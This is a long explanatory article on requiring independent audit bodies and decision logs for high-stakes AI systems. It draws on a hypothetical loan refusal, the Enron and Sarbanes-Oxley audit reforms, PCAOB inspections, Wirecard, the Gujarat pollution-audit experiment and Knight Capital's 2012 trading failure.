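# Requiring human audit bodies and decision logs for high-stakes AI systems

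## What audit bodies and decision logs are, and why people want them required

An audit body is a group of people whose job is to check an organisation's conduct against stated criteria, such as a committee of a company's board, an outside firm or a public inspectorate. A decision log is a time-stamped record of an AI system's inputs, its decisions or actions, the version and rules in force, and the people who approved or changed the result. Some lawmakers, regulators and researchers want the law to require both wherever AI systems make or carry out high-stakes decisions, such as those about credit, jobs, medical care or physical safety. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to build logging into certain sensitive systems, and Illinois has an audit law for developers of the most capable models.

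### An example: a refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a $20,000 loan, and an AI system that the bank rents from a software company refuses her within seconds. The system has mistakenly included an unpaid debt that belongs to another person with the same name, which pushed her score just under the bank's cut-off.

Suppose the bank keeps only her application and the outcome. She knows her own finances and that she was refused, but she can only suspect that something went wrong. The bank can rerun her application, but the new result is weak evidence about the old one if the software company has since updated the model or the debt has dropped out of the data feed. A regulator can count approvals and refusals across all the bank's loan applications and might notice an odd pattern, but it can't trace a single refusal to its cause, so it has to mostly trust the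 bank's explanation.

Now suppose the system writes a full log and nobody reads it. The entry for her application contains the debt, the score, the cut-off, the model version and the fact that no employee looked at the case. The bank could find the mistake in an afternoon but has no particular reason to look. The applicant could find it if she thought to ask and a court or statute gave her access. The regulator could demand the file if something prompted it to. If the same fault has affected four hundred other people, their entries are in the log too, and no one has compared them. The bank also holds the only copy, so its staff could change or delete entries before anyone asked for them.

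Finally, suppose an independent body with a right of access reads a sample of refusals every quarter and checks the debts against the credit agencies' files. Its staff find the mismatch, search for the rest of the four hundred, and report to the bank's board and the regulator. The bank can now tell the applicant what went wrong, and the regulator has a finding that did not come from the bank. Even then, the log can prove that the debt was not hers, but it cannot show whether a debt of that size should justify refusing anyone a loan, or make the bank do anything for the other applicants affected.

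### Terms

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of a process, system or organisation against standards fixed in advance. The standards matter as much as the evidence, because an auditor who is asked only whether a loan system is fair has nothing to measure it against, but can check whether the bank counted debts against people who did not owe them. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, make the same point about online advertising. They argue that an auditor will get further by asking whether a platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act than by asking whether there is bias.

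A company's audit committee is a group of board members, independent of management, that appoints and oversees the outside auditor and receives complaints. An independent auditor is an outside person or firm that examines an organisation and reports a conclusion, with no stake in what it finds. Internal controls are the procedures an organisation uses to make sure its staff follow its rules and its records are accurate. At the bank, one such control might require a matching date of birth before a debt counts against anyone.

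Audits vary in how independent the auditor is. By convention, a company examines its own products in a first-party audit, a customer examines a supplier in a second-party audit, and an outsider engaged for the purpose does the examining in a third-party audit. But Raji and colleagues think that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the company under audit picks and pays the outsider, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards.

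Verma and colleagues also distinguish auditability from two ideas that people often confuse with it. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. The bank would be transparent if it published a list of the data its system uses. Explainability means making the system's workings understandable, as the bank would do by telling the applicant that an unpaid debt had lowered her score. Auditability means that a system and the processes around it can be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards. This depends on such things as documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

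A system can have one of these properties without the others. An auditor can establish that the debt belonged to someone else without knowing how the model turns debts into scores, and the bank can give the applicant a clear explanation that nobody can check. A large part of the appeal of logs is that they can be useful before anyone understands how a complex model reaches its outputs. But to find out whether the model indirectly marks down certain neighbourhoods, an auditor would want much more than log entries, and Verma and colleagues accordingly count transparency and explainability as aids to auditing.

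### The argument for a mandate

The argument for compulsion has four premises.

1. Those who build and run an AI system know far more about it than those it affects. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how the leading AI companies build, test and safeguard their systems. With decisions like the loan there is a complication, which is that the knowledge may lie scattered. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes such decisions as chains that run through model providers, software suppliers, cloud services and the company that deals with the customer. The company with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The bank may know more than the applicant and still not know enough.

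2. The operator usually gains from silence. A wrongful refusal that nobody discovers costs the bank one customer's interest payments, while one that it discloses invites claims and a regulator's attention. HireVue, a seller of automated interviewing software, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope and handled the publicity, and according to Raji and colleagues it made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results. The incentive is not equally strong everywhere. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney got 14, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than the rest. The team suspects that the biggest developers want to stay off the bottom of the ranking but have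 little reason to aim for the top. That is a conjecture from where the scores happen to fall, though a reasonable one.

3. Evidence disappears unless someone records it at the time. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, Piernot reports, but leave out the model version, the prompt (the instructions that the model received), the documents it retrieved and the thresholds that shaped the result. Providers meanwhile update or replace the model, so that a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. After that it may be impossible to establish which configuration refused the loan. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, drew the accountant's moral: without records made at the time, and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.

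4. What companies disclose voluntarily is selective. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined thirty prominent AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as sending email or making payments. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers reported capability scores for nine, often without any matching safety evaluation. For twelve, users got no monitoring of usage, or only a notice on reaching a usage limit. The researchers worked from public material and correspondence, so a blank means that they found no published result and not that nobody ran the test. They did invite corrections, and received substantive comments on only four of the thirty.

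Some evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure has also been shrinking. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added new companies, but some developers clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies in the index, published how much computation and energy went into its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

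Supporters conclude that outsiders will see the evidence they need only if the law requires operators to record it and show it to someone. A legislature could order operators to publish it, but Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so the public needs auditors who can read them in private and report on them honestly. In the loan example, nobody wants the bank to publish its customers' debts.

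The argument seems strongest on records and access. It seems weaker on the auditors who would read those records, because nothing in it guarantees that they will be competent or free to report what they find. The figures on selective disclosure concern what developers publish about their products, so applying them to how a bank or an insurer documents individual decisions requires an inference.

### Where the proposals came from

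Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, recommended both decision logs and audit bodies in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). He proposed detailed audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders, internal boards to review failures and near misses, and independent oversight by government agencies, insurers, accounting firms and others. In one of his examples, trading algorithms had caused sudden market crashes, and market managers with adequate logs of the trades could often repair the damage. He conceded that the oversight structures "need much deeper discussions".

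Later that year, Shneiderman (2020) arranged fifteen recommendations by level in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*. The first is audit trails, which are the responsibility of software teams. The twelfth is external audits by accounting firms, which fall under independent oversight of the whole industry. It is unclear from the list alone whether the accounting firms would read the audit trails.

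*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, a 2021 paper by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, combined audit bodies with decision logs. It proposed that independent auditors check whether highly automated systems were assessed for risks before use, keep an audit trail during use, and follow the rules of the place where they operate. The auditors would apply yes-or-no criteria, which would work well for checking the stray debt but rather badly for judging whether the cut-off was fair. The paper proposed enforcement through insurers, who could require an audit before offering cover; courts, which could make audits part of the standard of care; and government agencies with the power to fine companies or shut them down.

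Falco and colleagues took financial auditing as their model. They wrote that people trust independent auditors' reports except in cases of malfeasance and fraud, as at the energy company Enron in 2001. That is a large exception, because fraud is one of the things people most want auditors to catch. The group was more guarded about logs. In aviation, the recorder is only one input to a human investigation, which also gathers testimony and physical evidence. They found that investigators of accidents with robots and other AI systems had neither a standard recorder nor a standard procedure.

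Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation and a doctoral student at Berkeley, designed her plan around the journalists, academics, law firms and civil society groups who had exposed faulty algorithms from outside, sometimes under threat of legal action. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes the plan. A national incident-reporting system would help decide what to audit first, an oversight board would certify auditors and set their standards, and certified auditors would get access to company data through a regulator, probably the Federal Trade Commission.

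This plan depends mainly on giving auditors access to confidential information. In the later paper, Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, in areas including nursing homes, organic food and company accounts, and found that all of them gave auditors some access of this kind. Outsiders who examine AI systems mostly have none, which they rank as the most significant weakness of AI auditing. Incident reports alone cannot make up for this. People in poorer and minority districts are less likely to complain even about the state of their streets, and a loan applicant who never hears of the stray debt cannot report it.

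### Objections and five questions

A poor audit can do harm by making a system seem more trustworthy than it is. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy by a civil liberties group's method while, as Raji and colleagues point out, it faced legal action over where it had got its pictures of faces. An auditor who depends on the audited company for fees and repeat business has a reason to be lenient. People who must check a stream of automated decisions may only have time to approve them, and *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. A log detailed enough to reconstruct a loan decision also contains private financial data that could be stolen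 or misused. Companies fear for their trade secrets, though Raji and colleagues reply that access can be partial and indirect. Compliance also costs money. By one estimate that they cite, listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million to meet the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law passed after the Enron scandal.

The strength of these objections depends on the mandate. One law might require the bank to keep a log for five years without showing it to anyone, while another might send in a publicly paid inspector with the power to stop the lending. Mandates can be compared using five questions.

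1. What must the organisation record? An entry without the debt or the cut-off could not have explained the refusal.
2. Who writes the record? The bank and its software supplier each have their own opportunities, and their own reasons, to leave something out.
3. Who may read it? The answer could be the bank's own staff, the applicant, an outside auditor, a regulator or the public, and each might see a different part.
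4. Who appoints and pays the reader? A bank that can replace its auditor next year has a hold over what the auditor writes this year.
5. What follows from a bad finding? The bank might have to reconsider the application, pay a fine or switch the system off, or it might have to do nothing at all.

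## Company audits after Enron: the Sarbanes-Oxley model and who pays the auditor

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, and people who want audits of AI systems often take these audits as their model. The company under audit hires and pays the auditor. Congress rewrote many of the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Arthur Andersen, an auditor with a great deal to lose, approved Enron's accounts not long before the company collapsed.

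### How Enron's audit failed

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), it had kept billions of dollars of activity off its books to make its finances look better than they were. Some of this activity went through the LJM investment funds, which Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and ran. Enron presented four further deals, the Raptors, as protection against losses on its investments. But the protection depended largely on the value of Enron's own shares, so it would weaken when the company got into trouble.

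Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and sold it consulting, a combination Enron called an "integrated audit". In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and a similar partnership and about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, so its auditors were checking their colleagues' work when they examined those deals.

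In February 2001, some of Andersen's accountants discussed their doubts about Enron, including Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he was earning from the partnerships, according to House investigation documents reported by Fox News (2015). The firm decided to keep Enron as a client, estimating that it could manage the risks and that fees might reach $100 million a year. In March, it removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators that they had not known about Andersen's concerns or Bass's removal.

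A former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school chaired Enron's audit committee for more than ten years, and the committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year. But he rarely spoke to the auditors outside official meetings, and the other members whom investigators interviewed never did. When Senator Susan Collins asked him at a hearing whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

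Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, denied that fees had made the firm less vigilant. In a television interview that the publication CFO reported, he said Enron brought in a fraction of one percent of the fees of a $10 billion organisation. His figure is right, but the whole firm's income is the wrong measure, because the partners who served Enron had to decide how hard to press it. For them, losing a client worth a million dollars a week would presumably have been a disaster.

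Andersen later fired the partner in charge of the audit. Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* reported that the firm disclosed the destruction of thousands of documents and e-mails after it learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, was investigating Enron's accounts. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict, but the damage to Andersen's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

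### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Public Law 107-204) in July 2002. The Act defines an audit as an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's financial statements, under set rules, to give an opinion on them. Much of the rest of the Act is meant to make that opinion more reliable.

Section 301 makes the board's audit committee, rather than the executives, "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, and oversight" of the auditor, according to the text reproduced in Fulcrum's *Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley*. The committee also settles disagreements between the auditor and management. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company, as one of Enron's directors did when he received $493,914 in 2000. The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones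 from employees. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks these rules and fails to correct the violation.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for internal controls, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any serious weakness in those controls and any fraud by managers. A related section sets a prison term of up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false report.

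Section 404 covers a company's controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a second employee must approve large payments. Under section 404(a), management must assess every year whether these controls work. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must then test them and report its own opinion. Management cannot call the controls effective if they have even one "material weakness", a flaw that could plausibly let a significant error into the accounts. All public companies must comply with 404(a), but lawmakers and the SEC have since exempted many smaller and younger ones from 404(b), including companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands.

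Other provisions respond to what happened at Andersen. An audit firm may no longer do an audit client's bookkeeping or internal auditing, or design its financial information systems, though it may give tax advice if the audit committee approves. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another after five years. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, in enough detail to support their conclusions. Anyone who destroys documents to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

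Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body under the SEC's supervision that registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms do not choose their inspector or negotiate the price.

Under this system the company writes the financial records, and the auditor keeps separate records of how it checked them. The PCAOB can read the auditor's records, while investors see only the published accounts and the auditor's opinion. An unfavourable opinion harms a company mainly by alarming investors, lenders and the SEC, but the company can stay in business. The company still pays for the audit. The Act moved the choice of auditor from the executives to a committee of directors, which helps only if the committee asks more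 questions than Enron's did.

### What section 404 costs and what it achieves

Auditors do not bill separately for testing controls. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, therefore examined how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. Among 98 companies, the median increase was $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change, and fees roughly levelled off afterwards. Companies also pay for their own staff and software. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti put these internal costs at about $700,000 a year for companies with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. GAO cautioned that its samples do not represent all companies, but its earlier research found that small companies pay more in proportion to their size.

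The burden may also grow without any change in the law. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. Both accounts could be true if auditors who fear a bad inspection collect more documentation under the same standard.

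Critics made a broader case at a House hearing in June 2025. The chief executive of Arcutis, which makes skin treatments, said the company had spent $11 million on section 404(b) since its founding in 2016, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Allen (2025) presented evidence that the auditor's attestation may reduce investment in innovation at young firms of any size. Cunningham (2025), a corporate governance scholar at the University of Delaware, testified that the costs deter companies from going public and that active investors often find the disclosures redundant. GAO could not establish whether the exemptions had led more companies to go public.

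It is hard to show that attestation makes accounts more accurate. One measure is how often companies restate their accounts, or correct figures they have already published. From 2014 to 2016, according to SEC data cited by GAO, an average of 2.5 percent of the smallest companies, which were exempt from attestation, made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies, which were not exempt. The rate was 4 percent among "emerging growth companies", which are also exempt, but these are mostly young firms that would probably make more mistakes under any rules.

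Audits can also be judged by whether they warn of trouble in time. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. In 34 percent of cases, the auditor had given an unfavourable opinion on the controls during the misstated period or the year before. In the other 66 percent, it had approved the controls and changed its opinion only after the problem became public. Similarly, a 2017 study of 127 fraud cases found that auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in only 36. In GAO's own review of 100 restatements, management cited ineffective controls in 93, but by then the companies had admitted publishing wrong figures and could hardly claim that their controls were working.

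Attestation also has benefits that these numbers don't measure. Several audit committee members told GAO that it had made their companies more disciplined about accounting, and some research suggests that investors demand a higher return from companies that go without it. Attestation therefore probably improves record-keeping and investor confidence, but it has produced a warning in roughly a third of the cases where one was most needed.

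### The inspectors of the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. In these audits, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right.

Inspectors found serious gaps in 12 percent of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audits they examined in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and 20 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Across all firms, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate how often ordinary audits fall short. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*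 (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, also warns against treating the rates as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Even so, more than twenty years after the Act, inspectors still found serious gaps in at least a fifth of the audits they examined at the best-resourced firms.

Then the rate suddenly dropped. The Big Four's combined rate for 2025 was 8 percent, with Deloitte and EY at 5 percent each, PwC at 9 and KPMG at 13 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34 and 33 percent.

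George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. The year before, the PCAOB published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement and dated all four reports the same day. This time it offered no explanation, and the reports were dated up to nine weeks apart. An audit firm can privately contest draft findings before the PCAOB's board within 30 days and then privately appeal to the SEC. Kramer suspects that some firms got findings removed, more likely by the board than by the SEC.

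Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the firms may simply have done better work. Outsiders cannot find out, because the Act keeps the exchanges between inspectors and firms confidential. Kramer also notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, whose rate had fallen from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. He adds that neither body has made clear whether these officials stood aside from EY's case.

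The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9 percent to the budget, about 5 percent to staff and roughly half to board members' pay. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to decide which clients to examine more closely. This might allow more inspections, but it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look.

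Publicity is one of the PCAOB's stronger tools, but the Act limits it too. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) published the withheld parts of two reports that September because the criticisms in them had not been resolved on those terms. The rule gives firms a good reason to fix problems quickly, but it also keeps clients from learning that the problems existed.

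### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that an audit can miss something as basic as whether a company's cash exists. It was listed in Frankfurt, so German and European rules applied, but it too hired and paid its outside auditor, EY, which approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trustee accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days.

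Auditors normally check a cash balance by asking the bank. The *Financial Times*, whose reporters had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years, reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. The country's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Anyone who audits an AI system from log files that its operator selected and exported is in much the same position as EY was with the trustee's documents.

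### An experiment with auditors' pay

The cases so far don't show what would happen if companies stopped choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market that worked that way. Three former SEC chairmen had supported a milder reform for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt it. So the four economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test pollution audits in which companies neither chose nor paid their auditors.

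Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator hardly used the reports because it did not believe them.

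The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
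3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers took the gap between each auditor's readings and the repeat readings, in standard deviations, and averaged it over the pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

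Towards the end, the same colleges also took repeat readings at plants in the old system. 29 percent of the auditors' readings at these plants had falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but Duflo and colleagues found that the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

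Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants that were not their customers. The drop in false passes was therefore not due to better firms joining the new system.

The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* converts to 28 percent. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalized violations. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold faced closure or disconnection in over 70 percent of the regulator's actions against them, compared with under 10 percent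 for plants less than 50 percent over the limit. More honest reports apparently changed behaviour only where a bad report had serious consequences.

The experiment has limits. The researchers tested the four parts as a package and can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimated fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. Two years may also be too short for plants to learn how to corrupt the people doing the repeat readings. The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

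Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the choice.

### Applying the model to AI

Several proposals borrow from company audits. Falco and colleagues modelled their independent AI audits on financial auditing. Germer calls for timely records and independent verification in criticising the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal AI law that Germer otherwise considers a meaningful step forward. A former deputy chief auditor at IBM, writing in Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), expects regulators to demand the same rigour for AI as for financial controls, and recalls that Sarbanes-Oxley also felt daunting before it became routine.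 The article advises audit committees to ask for a list of every AI system in use and to have problems reported to them continuously, because quarterly audits are too slow for systems that change daily.

The table takes the provisions one at a time. Its last row comes from Gujarat, since the Act contains nothing like it.

| Provision | Possible AI version | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit committee (section 301) | Directors without ties to management hire the AI auditor and receive complaints from staff and the public. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee. | Good on paper. Few directors could judge the technical work, and Enron's committee failed even with an accounting professor in the chair. |
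| Executives' certification (302) | A named executive certifies that required tests took place, that logs are complete and that the auditor knows of serious incidents. | Good for facts of this kind. A certificate that a system is "safe" would mean little. |
| Management's report on controls (404(a)) | The company reports each year whether its rules on approvals, access and model changes worked in practice. | Good. Staff can test such rules much as they test payment approvals. |
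| Auditor's attestation (404(b)) | An outsider tests the same controls and gives an opinion. Illinois has an audit duty for some developers. | Fair. The auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure, but has no agreed standard for whether the procedure is adequate. |
| Retention of audit papers | Auditors keep their test results, and operators keep the logs behind them, for a fixed number of years. | Good, though logs can be huge and full of personal data, and a retired model may be impossible to rerun. |
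| Limits on consulting | A firm may not audit a system that it helped to build, test or document. European law has independence rules for auditors of large platforms. | Good in principle. With few qualified evaluators, a strict ban could leave some companies without an auditor. |
| Inspection of auditors (PCAOB) | A public body repeats a sample of AI audits and publishes the results. | Needed, but hard to staff, and as open to political pressure as the PCAOB. |
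| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks (Gujarat) | A regulator assigns auditors and pays them from a levy on the industry. | Assignment and pay transfer easily. Rechecks work only for questions with a definite answer. |

The weak spots in the last column have a common cause, which is that AI safety lacks the settled rules and common unit of measurement that accounting has. Accountants have detailed rules for recording a sale or a debt, and they measure everything in money, so an auditor can say how large an error is and whether it is big enough to matter. Auditors can also check much of the evidence against sources outside the company, such as a bank's own record of a balance. In AI safety, nobody knows how to add a wrongful loan refusal to a leaked medical file and a dangerous answer about chemistry, or how many of each would amount to a material weakness. There are published standards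 for managing AI risk, but no settled rule for when a system is safe enough.

The IBM auditor's article favours the analogy but contains one of the better arguments against it. Traditional audits assume that someone can retrace a decision, which is often impossible with AI. The reasoning lies in statistical patterns that even the developers struggle to explain, and the same input can produce a different output on each run. Auditors would have to check whether the output falls within an acceptable range instead of whether staff followed the process correctly, and someone would first have to define that range.

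Cunningham's main complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley applies even where standards exist. "Compliance is not the same as accuracy", he told the House hearing, because a company can publish false figures despite strong controls or true ones despite weak controls. On this view, copying the Act would give AI companies well-kept approval forms without making their products any safer. Restatement figures give him some support.

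The objection is strongest when auditors claim to certify safety. It has less force when they check a plain fact, such as whether a person approved a payment or whether the company was using the model it had tested. A second auditor looking at the same evidence should get the same result. The Gujarat scheme depended on such agreement. Two teams that sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that the auditor was careless or dishonest. But two competent teams that test an AI model for dangerous behaviour may honestly reach different conclusions, so a bonus for agreeing with the second team would mostly teach auditors to guess its findings.

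## Trading records and bank model reviews: finance's existing rules for automated decisions

Brokers and banks have let software make decisions for decades, and they face rules about that software as well as annual audits of their accounts. Brokers must keep a record of every order, and since 2011 American regulators have advised banks to have independent experts challenge their statistical models. Few other industries have anything this close to decision logs and audit bodies, and firms covered by these rules are now starting to use AI agents.

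### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August a fault in its order router, the program that passes customers' orders to the exchanges, cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

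The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the whole order was filled. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

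When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In response to 212 small customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors were buying and selling at distorted prices.

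Knight had a usable record of the fault an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

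Senior employees noticed a huge position building up in one account. Knight had given that account a $2 million limit but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alert and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router was still sending orders, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

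More logging would not have helped much. Someone needed to be responsible for reading the messages, and the router needed an automatic cut-off for when its trading passed a limit. The cut-off was probably more important, because even an attentive employee would have needed several minutes to respond. The SEC suggested a simple control that would compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

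Since July 2011, the SEC's market access rule had also required brokers such as Knight to block erroneous orders before they reached an exchange, review their controls at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify that the controls complied. Knight's staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description of the controls left out an important trading group, and later reviewers spent much of their time correcting it before they could evaluate anything.

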